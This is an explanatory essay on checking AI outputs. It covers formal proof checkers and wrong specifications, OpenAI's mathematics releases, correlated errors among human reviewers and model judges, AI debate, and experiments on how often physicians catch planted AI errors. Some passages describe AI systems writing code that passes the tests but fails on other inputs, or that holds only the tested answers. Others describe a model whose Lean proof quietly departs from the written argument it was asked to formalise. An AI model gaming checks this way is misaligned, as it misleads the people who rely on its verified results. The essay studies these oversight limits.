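Suppose the benefits office pays €600 a month minus half of the applicant's income, and never less than zero. A short program does this in two branches. If income is below €1,200, it pays €600 minus half the income. Otherwise it pays nothing. The office wants to know, among other things, that the program never produces a negative payment. In the first branch, half the income is less than €600, so the payment is positive. In the second, the payment is zero. These two cases cover every possible income, including ones that no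 applicant has ever had.

Suppose an AI system writes the program and puts €1,300 where €1,200 should be. Someone who earns €1,250 would then get a payment of minus €25. Verification fails at once, because an income below €1,300 does not guarantee that half of it is below €600. Tests may miss the mistake. The program gives the right answer for incomes of €0, €500, €1,000, €1,500 and €2,000, and a test of twenty incomes picked at random between €0 and €3,000 would miss the faulty range about half the time.

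A good tester would try values close to €1,200, and where a program has only a few possible inputs, testing all of them is as good as a proof. But real programs usually have too many combinations of inputs to test them all. An AI system that has access to the tests or was trained on them can also write code that passes them but fails on other inputs. In the extreme case, a program that contains only the correct answers for the five incomes above would pass.

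Ding and colleagues rank formal verifiers above tests and physical experiments, with human and model judgements near the bottom. An experiment can also be a faulty check. They note that later scrutiny of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds, questioned how it had identified what it had made. Even when a robot mixes and heats the right powders, the claim of a new material depends on whether someone interpreted the measurements correctly.

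One advantage of tests over proofs is that they run the actual program on an actual computer. A proof about the source code relies on the compiler, hardware and data behaving as the specification assumes, and a test may show that one of them doesn't.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Neither Lean nor a verification tool can determine whether the specification matches what people meant. Suppose the office has an income limit of €1,500 and writes the test as "1,500 minus income is at least 0". An applicant with an income of €2,000 should fail, because 1,500 − 2,000 is −500.

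But suppose whoever translates the test into Lean declares the amounts to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines subtraction to stop at zero, and 1,500 − 2,000 equals 0. The applicant passes, because 0 is at least 0. Lean will also accept a one-line proof that, for every income, 1,500 minus income is at least 0. The proof is correct, but an office that relied on it would pay people of any income.

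A specification can also be correct but incomplete. If the office asks only that the program never pay anyone above the limit, a program that pays nobody meets the specification.

An easy precaution is to try the formal statement on cases with known answers before proving anything. An applicant with €2,000 who passes the test exposes the first mistake, and one with no income who gets nothing exposes the second. This catches only the mistakes that somebody thinks to look for. How hard a specification is to check depends on the subject. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, argues that some forms of checking take little effort and are limited in scope, while others demand almost the skill needed to do the work. A clerk can check an income limit against the regulations, but checking a statement in advanced mathematics may require knowing both the field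 and the conventions of Lean.

Even a faithful specification can rest on a false assumption about the world. The verified program calculates the right payment for the income figure it receives, but the income register may be three months out of date, or the payslips may belong to another person with the same name. Somebody has to check the data against the applicant's circumstances, because a proof about the program doesn't show that its input is correct.

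### When the formal proof differs from the written one

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. The company released a paper for people to read and a version in Lean.

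*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. One step in the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives, which measure how quickly the function changes. To control a given number of derivatives of the result, the written proof uses four more derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. In a step about the fluid's pressure, both the estimate and the argument for it differ.

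Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen. An AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof and has to produce a Lean proof. It revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and acceptance depends only on whether the attempt proves the statement. A mistake in the written proof therefore pushes the system to find another route. In a small demonstration, they gave a ChatGPT model the faulty factorisation from the earlier example as a "proof" and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

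They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Whether the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants to rely on. A different valid proof is just as good for someone who needs only the theorem, provided the formal statement is the right one. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate in her own work is relying on something the Lean code does not establish.

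Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program, however good, can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do that. Their result does not establish how often translations of ordinary texts go wrong, however, and they examine only a handful of cases. They also report that ChatGPT found both Navier–Stokes discrepancies in a little over three minutes each, after the researchers told it where to look. AI may therefore make mismatches easier to find, although its opinion that a translation is faithful would not be a proof.

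### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by an internal model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group on how to publish them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not.

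OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors and promised to fix problems quickly and keep earlier versions public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the collection as raw research data rather than finished papers.

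Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus for a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had formalised the argument as written. Lean also tracks which theorems depend on which, so a gap in one proof shows up in every result that uses it.

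These corrections affect 17 of 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%, but that isn't an error rate. It counts only the problems found in the first days, and some of the 14 revisions were as minor as an outdated citation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs nobody has yet verified in Lean, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and outsiders cannot judge how reliable it is on a new one without seeing the failures.

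Formalisation may be very uneven across fields. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University says that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, because specialists could have started with the results whose logic was already secure and spent their time on what the formal statements meant and whether the results were new.

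Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Mathematics may be the field best suited to machine checking, but outsiders can't check this proof while OpenAI withholds it.

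### How close to zero?

Naito makes an exception for such fields, naming theorem proving, the verification of programs against specifications, and closed physical simulations. According to the preprint, separating the AI that generates outputs from a deterministic layer that checks them could theoretically bring the effective error rate close to zero.

This is right if "error" means a failure to meet the specification. For errors in the sense that matters to an applicant, the limit is less comfortable:

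share of accepted outputs that are wrong ≤ q + u

Here q is the share of accepted outputs that break the specification, and u is the share for which the specification is wrong or its assumptions are false. A perfect checker reduces q to zero but does not change u. In Naito's third example, a program can confirm that a simulated bridge obeys the equations of the simulation, but the real bridge may still fall down if the engineers entered the wrong wind speed.

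Worse, u can be higher among accepted outputs than among those submitted. Suppose an AI system receives 100 formal statements, two of which are accidentally so weak that they are trivial to prove, like the income test above. The system proves both of these and 20 of the 98 correct ones. Although 2% of the statements it received were wrong, 9% of the accepted proofs (2 of 22) prove the wrong thing. The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever faulty statements are easier to prove than sound ones. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

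How much human work is left depends on how often someone needs a new specification. Naito argues elsewhere in the preprint that automated checks do not raise the limit on human reviewing capacity, because people still have to verify what the checking tools produce. This objection is fair for an AI tool that gives an opinion on each draft, but much weaker for a proof checker, which experts can examine once and then use on any number of outputs. In the benefits office, one formal version of the payment rule could serve for every applicant until the law changes, so doubling the number of applications would not double the work of checking the rule. In research, almost every theorem needs its own statement, so people have more statements to read as output grows.

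A shared specification can also repeat one error across many cases. If the office's formal rule misstates how to treat part-time workers, and 5% of applicants work part-time, all of their payments may be wrong. With 180 applications a day, that would be nine wrong decisions, compared with the 3.6 that the AI system would have produced with no check at all, and all nine would have valid proofs. But once someone notices the error, a single correction fixes the rule for everyone. The office could justify several days of expert review for that one page of rules, but not for each letter.

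Naito limits the pessimistic argument to decisions where formal verification is impossible and the losses are high, and gives medicine, diplomacy and court judgments as examples. A single case can fall partly inside and partly outside these limits, as the refusal letter does.

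## What can a reviewer do when no such check exists?

Nobody can look up whether the applicant in the refusal letter had a good reason to leave her job. Claims like this are common in the work that organisations most want a human to review, and the correct answer may be missing for four different reasons.

### Why nobody knows the answer in advance

The outcome may come late. A doctor who approves an AI-drafted cancer treatment plan may wait five years to learn whether the disease returns.

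People may see the outcome only for the option they chose. If a patient has surgery, nobody finds out how she would have done on medication. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

The inputs may be incomplete, and a reviewer can't fix this by reading the draft more carefully. The doctor may not know that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, and a government adviser can't know how other countries will respond to a new tariff. Naito points out that the physical and social worlds are not closed systems, so any model of them leaves something out.

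Finally, people may disagree about the standard. Two judges with the same file may choose different sentences because one cares more about punishment and the other about rehabilitation. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, most open-ended text has no agreed standard of success. An analysis can mislead by leaving out or overstressing some of the evidence, even if every statement in it is true.

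| Decision | When the outcome appears | What nobody sees | What people may dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Days to years later | The same patient on another treatment | Longer life or fewer side effects |
| Bail | Weeks to months later | What a detained defendant would have done | How much risk justifies custody |
| Sentencing | Years later | The same offender after another sentence | What a sentence is for |
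| Policy advice | Often years later | The same country under another policy | Whose interests count most |

A reviewer can wait for a late outcome and may be able to get a missing fact by phone, but neither will make two judges agree on the purpose of a criminal sentence.

### What outcome statistics can show

Outcome statistics work best when there are many similar cases, the results arrive reasonably soon, and someone records them whatever the decision was. The benefits office could meet all three conditions for the claim "You will probably find work within six months." If 700 of 1,000 applicants who receive this message find work in time, the office knows that "probably" means about 70% in this context. It still can't tell a particular applicant whether she will find work in time.

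The third condition fails in bail decisions. Suppose a court follows an AI system's advice on 1,000 defendants, releasing 600 and detaining 400. Sixty of those released don't return for trial. The court knows that these 60 releases went wrong, but any number of the 400 detained defendants might have returned, so the total number of mistakes is between 60 and 460. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A court that reports only the 10% failure rate among released defendants can lower that rate by detaining more people, which will make the AI system appear more accurate.

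A court can recover some of the missing information if chance decides which judge hears each case. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and six fail to return. A lenient judge releases 70, and eight fail to return. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the ten extra defendants account for only two extra failures, so eight of the ten people whom only the strict judge detains would have come back. The court learns nothing from this comparison about the 30 whom both judges detain.

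Medical records are also misleading because doctors tend to give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so more patients may die after it than after milder treatment, even if it helps. The same problem arises when a hospital compares cases in which doctors followed an AI system with cases in which they overrode it, because they may override it mostly in difficult cases. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning treatments at random. It can show which treatment works better on average, but not which would have been better for a particular patient.

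Late results are also likely to be out of date. If an outcome takes five years to appear, the hospital will probably have replaced the AI system by then. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that when the system that generates answers becomes stronger, more of its wrong answers pass an unchanged check, and recommends remeasuring the check's error rate after every such change.

Even with good statistics, a reviewer still has to decide what to count. Reoffending rates show how well a sentence prevents crime, but not whether it was too harsh for the offence. For policy advice there may be no statistics, since a country makes a given change to its pension age only once and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

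### The reviewer's own sense of what is right

Without an outcome to check against, the reviewer relies on her own sense of what is sound. Naito calls this an "intrinsic" standard, in contrast to an "extrinsic" one such as the normal range of a gauge. Two careful reviewers may disagree, whereas two operators reading the same gauge should not. An engineer can test a suspect thermometer against another one, but a reviewer has nothing obvious to test her judgement against if it has drifted.

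Unlike a gauge, an AI system can also give reasons for its output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A reviewer can usually judge a colleague's conclusion partly by the quality of his reasoning, but the quality of an AI system's prose may be a much poorer guide to whether its conclusion is right.

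The contrast is a matter of degree. People choose the safe range for a gauge, and a plant can fail while every reading is normal. An office can also write down part of the standard its reviewers apply. It might list the reasons it accepts for leaving a job, such as unsafe conditions or unpaid wages, and attach past appeal decisions. The reviewer still has to judge whether a case fits the list, but two reviewers are more likely to reach the same answer, and when they don't, they can discuss why.

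Such lists may help most with omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models find planted errors in step-by-step reasoning, and omissions were the hardest kind for both. Models found 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% with one that described the types of error, with a false-alarm rate on sound reasoning of 20% in both cases. Telling them to look for omissions raised detection to 90%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the models distinguished faulty reasoning from sound, was about 0.3, 1.6 and 1.3 for the three instructions. The list of error types made the models better at this distinction. Compared with the list, the narrower instruction mostly made them quicker to object. These results don't show whether people would improve as much with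 a similar list.

### Does checking mean doing the work again?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many tasks. To identify an error in an AI-written analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If she already knows it, the AI has contributed nothing, and if she doesn't, a proper check means repeating the work the AI was supposed to save.

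A reviewer can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A benefit payment above the legal maximum is wrong whatever the correct payment is. Osano calls such checks "bounded". A student who cannot solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. Deciding which type of curve a population's growth follows is an "unbounded" check, and it can take more skill than building the model, because a plausible mistake is harder to catch than to avoid.

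Many quick checks can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. A payment above the maximum must be wrong, but one below it may be wrong too. For some tasks, no quick check is adequate. If an AI system summarises 50 pages of witness statements, a police officer has to read the statements to find out whether the summary left out a threat. Searching them for words such as "knife" or "kill" would miss a threat phrased differently.

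The benefits office probably has drafts of both kinds. Suppose that 30% of drafts depend on a question such as whether the applicant had good reason to leave, and that to check those, the reviewer must spend 40 minutes redoing the whole decision after the standard 12-minute check. The average time per draft rises from 12 minutes to 24, and the office can handle 90 drafts a day instead of 180, which is still more than the 54 it could write by hand. The time savings disappear only when the reviewer has to redo 70% of the decisions. So the office can review the drafts and still save time, but much less than a manager would expect from the 12-minute figure.

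### Judging first and looking elsewhere

A reviewer who redoes part of the work should ideally do it before opening the draft. She could read the applicant's statement, note whether the reason for leaving seems good, and only then see what the AI system concluded. If she reads the draft first, it may shape her view. Judging only the disputed question takes less work than writing the whole decision. However, her judgment can only be as good as her knowledge of the subject, and experiments are needed to show how much this approach improves error detection.

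An independent judgement also helps little if it rests on the same false information. Naito cites a study by Omar and colleagues, who inserted a single invented test result or symptom into descriptions of patients. Six large language models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 82% of cases. A reviewer who compares such an output with the same description will find that they agree. To catch the error, she has to go back to the laboratory record or ask the patient. In the benefits office, the reviewer would similarly have to call the applicant's former employer.

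This kind of evidence is valuable because it can contradict both the AI system and the reviewer, but it isn't always available. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, which lets a reviewer read how they work. But they had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

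### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If one reviewer might miss an error, the obvious remedy is to add another, as the AI Act does for remote biometric identification. The gain shrinks as the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. If each misses a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide), then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

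Two reviewers who each miss 20% of wrong drafts will both miss 4% of them if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. The table applies this to the invented office, which receives 3.6 wrong drafts a day. It assumes that either reviewer can stop a draft, that each rejects 10% of sound drafts, and that their false alarms are as closely correlated as their misses.

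| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Wrong decisions per day | Sound drafts rejected by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.14 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.43 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 | 10% |

Two reviewers can miss the same error because they had the same training, because the decisive payslip is hard for anyone to find, or because the draft is equally persuasive to both. The second reviewer may also check less carefully when she sees the first one's signature. An office can make shared errors less likely by hiding that signature and giving the two reviewers different starting points, such as the applicant's file for one and the draft for the other.

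Naito doubts that double-checking works when output is growing, because it adds work for people who are already short of time. The arithmetic supports this doubt when staff numbers are fixed. If the six reviewers check half of the drafts twice and the rest not at all, about 2 wrong drafts a day will get through, 1.8 of them without any review, compared with 0.72 when every draft is checked once. A second review is worthwhile only once every draft has had a first, or for a small group of cases where an error would be unusually harmful.

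### A second model

A second AI model is much cheaper than a second person. To measure how far models share blind spots, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

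effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding more models can't raise the total above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since the correct answer was a majority opinion. But a reviewer who treats nine matching verdicts as nearly certain would still be badly misled about what most people think.

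Voting helps only on cases where each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. On other cases, adding judges can make errors more likely. Suppose each of three models has a 60% chance of accepting a particular kind of wrong answer. Even if they decide independently, a majority will accept it 65% of the time, and with nine such models the figure rises to 73%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports this danger for AI judges that share blind spots.

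The evidence on how much models' errors overlap is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper type of AI grader and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same items. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This low overlap does not necessarily mean that one model will catch the faults another misses, because some of the models were strict and others permissive. A strict model's errors are mostly false alarms and a permissive one's are mostly misses, so their errors can differ even if the strict model also overlooks many of the faults that the permissive one lets through.

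Counting how often all the models fail together may be better than relying on correlations between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked at 67 models and found that pairwise correlation greatly understated how often all of them failed together. On open-ended mathematics and code, there were questions that every model got wrong, and no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on those. When the same science questions came with multiple-choice answers, such failures almost vanished, perhaps partly because some models guessed correctly. A multiple-choice test may therefore make a group of models look safer than it would be when checking free text.

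Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews on 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than two reviews by the other company's model found. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors, and the study is a single-author preprint.

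### Debate before a human judge

A second model may be more useful if it gives reasons against the draft that a person can then check. In AI debate (Irving and colleagues, 2018), two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 non-experts. Each question offered two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. Participants chose one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

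Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so giving up that belief and guessing would also have improved their accuracy. The result is encouraging for debate as a way to correct mistaken beliefs, but a benefits office could not rely on a judge who is wrong four times in ten.

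Combining separate judgements helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual answers after the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative, since people across the debate and discussion groups who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. An office could send cases to a specialist when the reviewer is unsure, although about a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

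The results for AI judges were much less consistent. When no beliefs were planted, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of identical models did worse when they had to reach a consensus. In panels without that requirement, a judge that was alone in its answer was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

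*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain such differences. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Both kinds of problem had answers that a program could check, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen with less well-defined work.

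For the benefits office, this suggests adding a short objection to each draft, with a page reference. An objection such as "The applicant's payslips on page 40 show two months without wages" takes a minute to check and might change the decision. But a critic that has only the file can't report what the former employer would say on the phone. And if the two sides agree on the facts but differ on whether caring for a sick parent is a good reason to leave a job, the reviewer has no error to find. Someone with authority over the office's policy has to decide, preferably once and in writing, so that the answer doesn't depend on which reviewer opens the file.

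## How often do reviewers catch AI errors?

The calculations for the benefits office assume that reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong drafts they examine. To measure a real detection rate, researchers need to know about every wrong output, including those that nobody noticed. Many therefore run experiments in which they plant the errors themselves.

### A heart-sound classifier that fails in steps

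In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers had edited the system's recommendations by hand, but told participants that it had been right 96% of the time in validation.

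The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the AI's errors. With 48 participants, the margin of error puts that share between about 51% and 66%. Guessing at random without the AI would have scored 50% on average.

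Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, and from the second block on it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the recommendation. Some of them must therefore have abandoned a correct answer. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

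The physicians also rejected correct recommendations. In the first block, they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them corrected its one error. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians did worse than the AI alone when the system was good, and worse than physicians working alone when it was bad.

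A real system may fail more gradually or only for some patients. A doctor at a bedside also has other information, such as how ill the patient looks, and is likely to be more tired and rushed than a volunteer with headphones in a quiet room.

### Mammograms and older systems

Experiments with mammograms (breast X-rays) have produced both higher and lower figures. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which means they overruled it in 52% to 67%.

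Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in only 20% of the cases with a wrong suggestion, moderately experienced radiologists in 25%, and very experienced radiologists in 46%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

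The fall from 80% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably helped the readers reach 80%. The scale also has more than two categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. Readers may therefore have recognised more than 20% to 46% of the errors.

Experience clearly helped in this study, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical education review, reports that junior staff agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

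### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives a one-word answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

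Blinded physicians scored the participants' reasoning. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

These averages cover all six cases, so they are not detection rates, but they allow a rough estimate. If the second group matched the first group's 90.5% on its three cases without planted errors, it must have been right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors to average 76.1% overall. Using the trial's adjusted difference for diagnoses, 18.3 points, lowers the estimate to about 54%, and the uncertainty around that difference gives a range of about 37% to 70%.

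Even this result may overstate how well a reviewer in the loop would do, because a reviewer always sees the AI's draft. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some correct answers probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that people find errors harder to catch in fluent text than in a bare label, because confident language can suggest more certainty than an answer deserves. It adds that the studies it identified had not tested this directly. The estimate of 54% to 62% is close to the 58% for heart sounds, but the two tasks differ too much for the comparison to show whether fluent text makes errors harder to catch.

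### What detection rate to assume

| Task | Reviewers | Wrong outputs that they overcame |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, older software | Experienced physicians | 52% to 67% |
| Mammograms, simulated AI | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Heart sounds, simulated failure | 48 physicians and final-year students | 58% |
| Written cases, ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | 22 physicians | About 54% to 62% (estimated) |

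The results range from 20% to 67%, all below the 80% that the benefits office assumes. If its reviewers recognised 67% of the 3.6 wrong drafts that arrive each day, about 1.2 would pass instead of 0.72. At 20%, about 2.9 would pass, causing an expected €2,880 of harm a day at the invented €1,000 per error. Review would then prevent only €720 of harm a day, less than the €1,764 that false alarms cost in the earlier calculation, although reviewers who defer to the AI that much would probably raise fewer false alarms.

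An office that has not tested its own reviewers would do better to assume that they catch about half of plausible errors than 80%. This figure is a starting point and won't hold everywhere. All four experiments are medical, and in the three newer ones between 30% and 100% of the outputs in question were wrong, compared with 2% in the office. None asked people to compare a long draft with a file. Some errors in a benefits letter, such as a payment above the legal maximum, are much easier to spot than a faint heart murmur, but a missing fact on page 40 may be harder.

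### Discrimination that no single case reveals

Some errors are visible only across many decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends interviews for 60 of every 100 male applicants and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who reads one rejected application may find the reasons sensible, since half of all applicants are rejected.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the Joint Research Centre's experiment with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was discriminatory or fair.

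People also "follow" a recommendation when it happens to match their own choice, so the 55% does not necessarily measure trust in the AI. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that the overseers "largely ignored" the advice. Whether they trusted the advice or ignored it, their review did not filter out the discrimination.

According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), replacing the discriminatory system with a fair one reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it, because the professionals had biases of their own. For this type of error, an employer would probably gain more from comparing the system's recommendations across groups before using it than from asking each recruiter to watch for bias.

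### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer can catch half of the AI's errors and still make the overall result worse by rejecting too many good outputs. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate error detection from "synergy", in which a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g).

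When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues studied using the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. Two of them turned out very differently:

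| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human review clearly worked in the bird task. The reviewers knew enough about birds to correct many of the AI's mistakes and to accept its help when they were unsure.

The type of task mattered too. For decisions between fixed options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). For creative tasks such as writing text or making images, they did slightly better (0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A person who approves or rejects an AI-written benefits decision is choosing between fixed options, even though the AI wrote the text, so the results for creative tasks are weak support for this kind of review.

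These averages give every error the same weight. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy if its doctors prevented the few errors that kill patients. Where the law requires a person to decide, an AI cannot decide alone, so the comparison with people alone is more useful.

Most of the experiments predate the wide use of language models, but a similar result appeared soon afterwards. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

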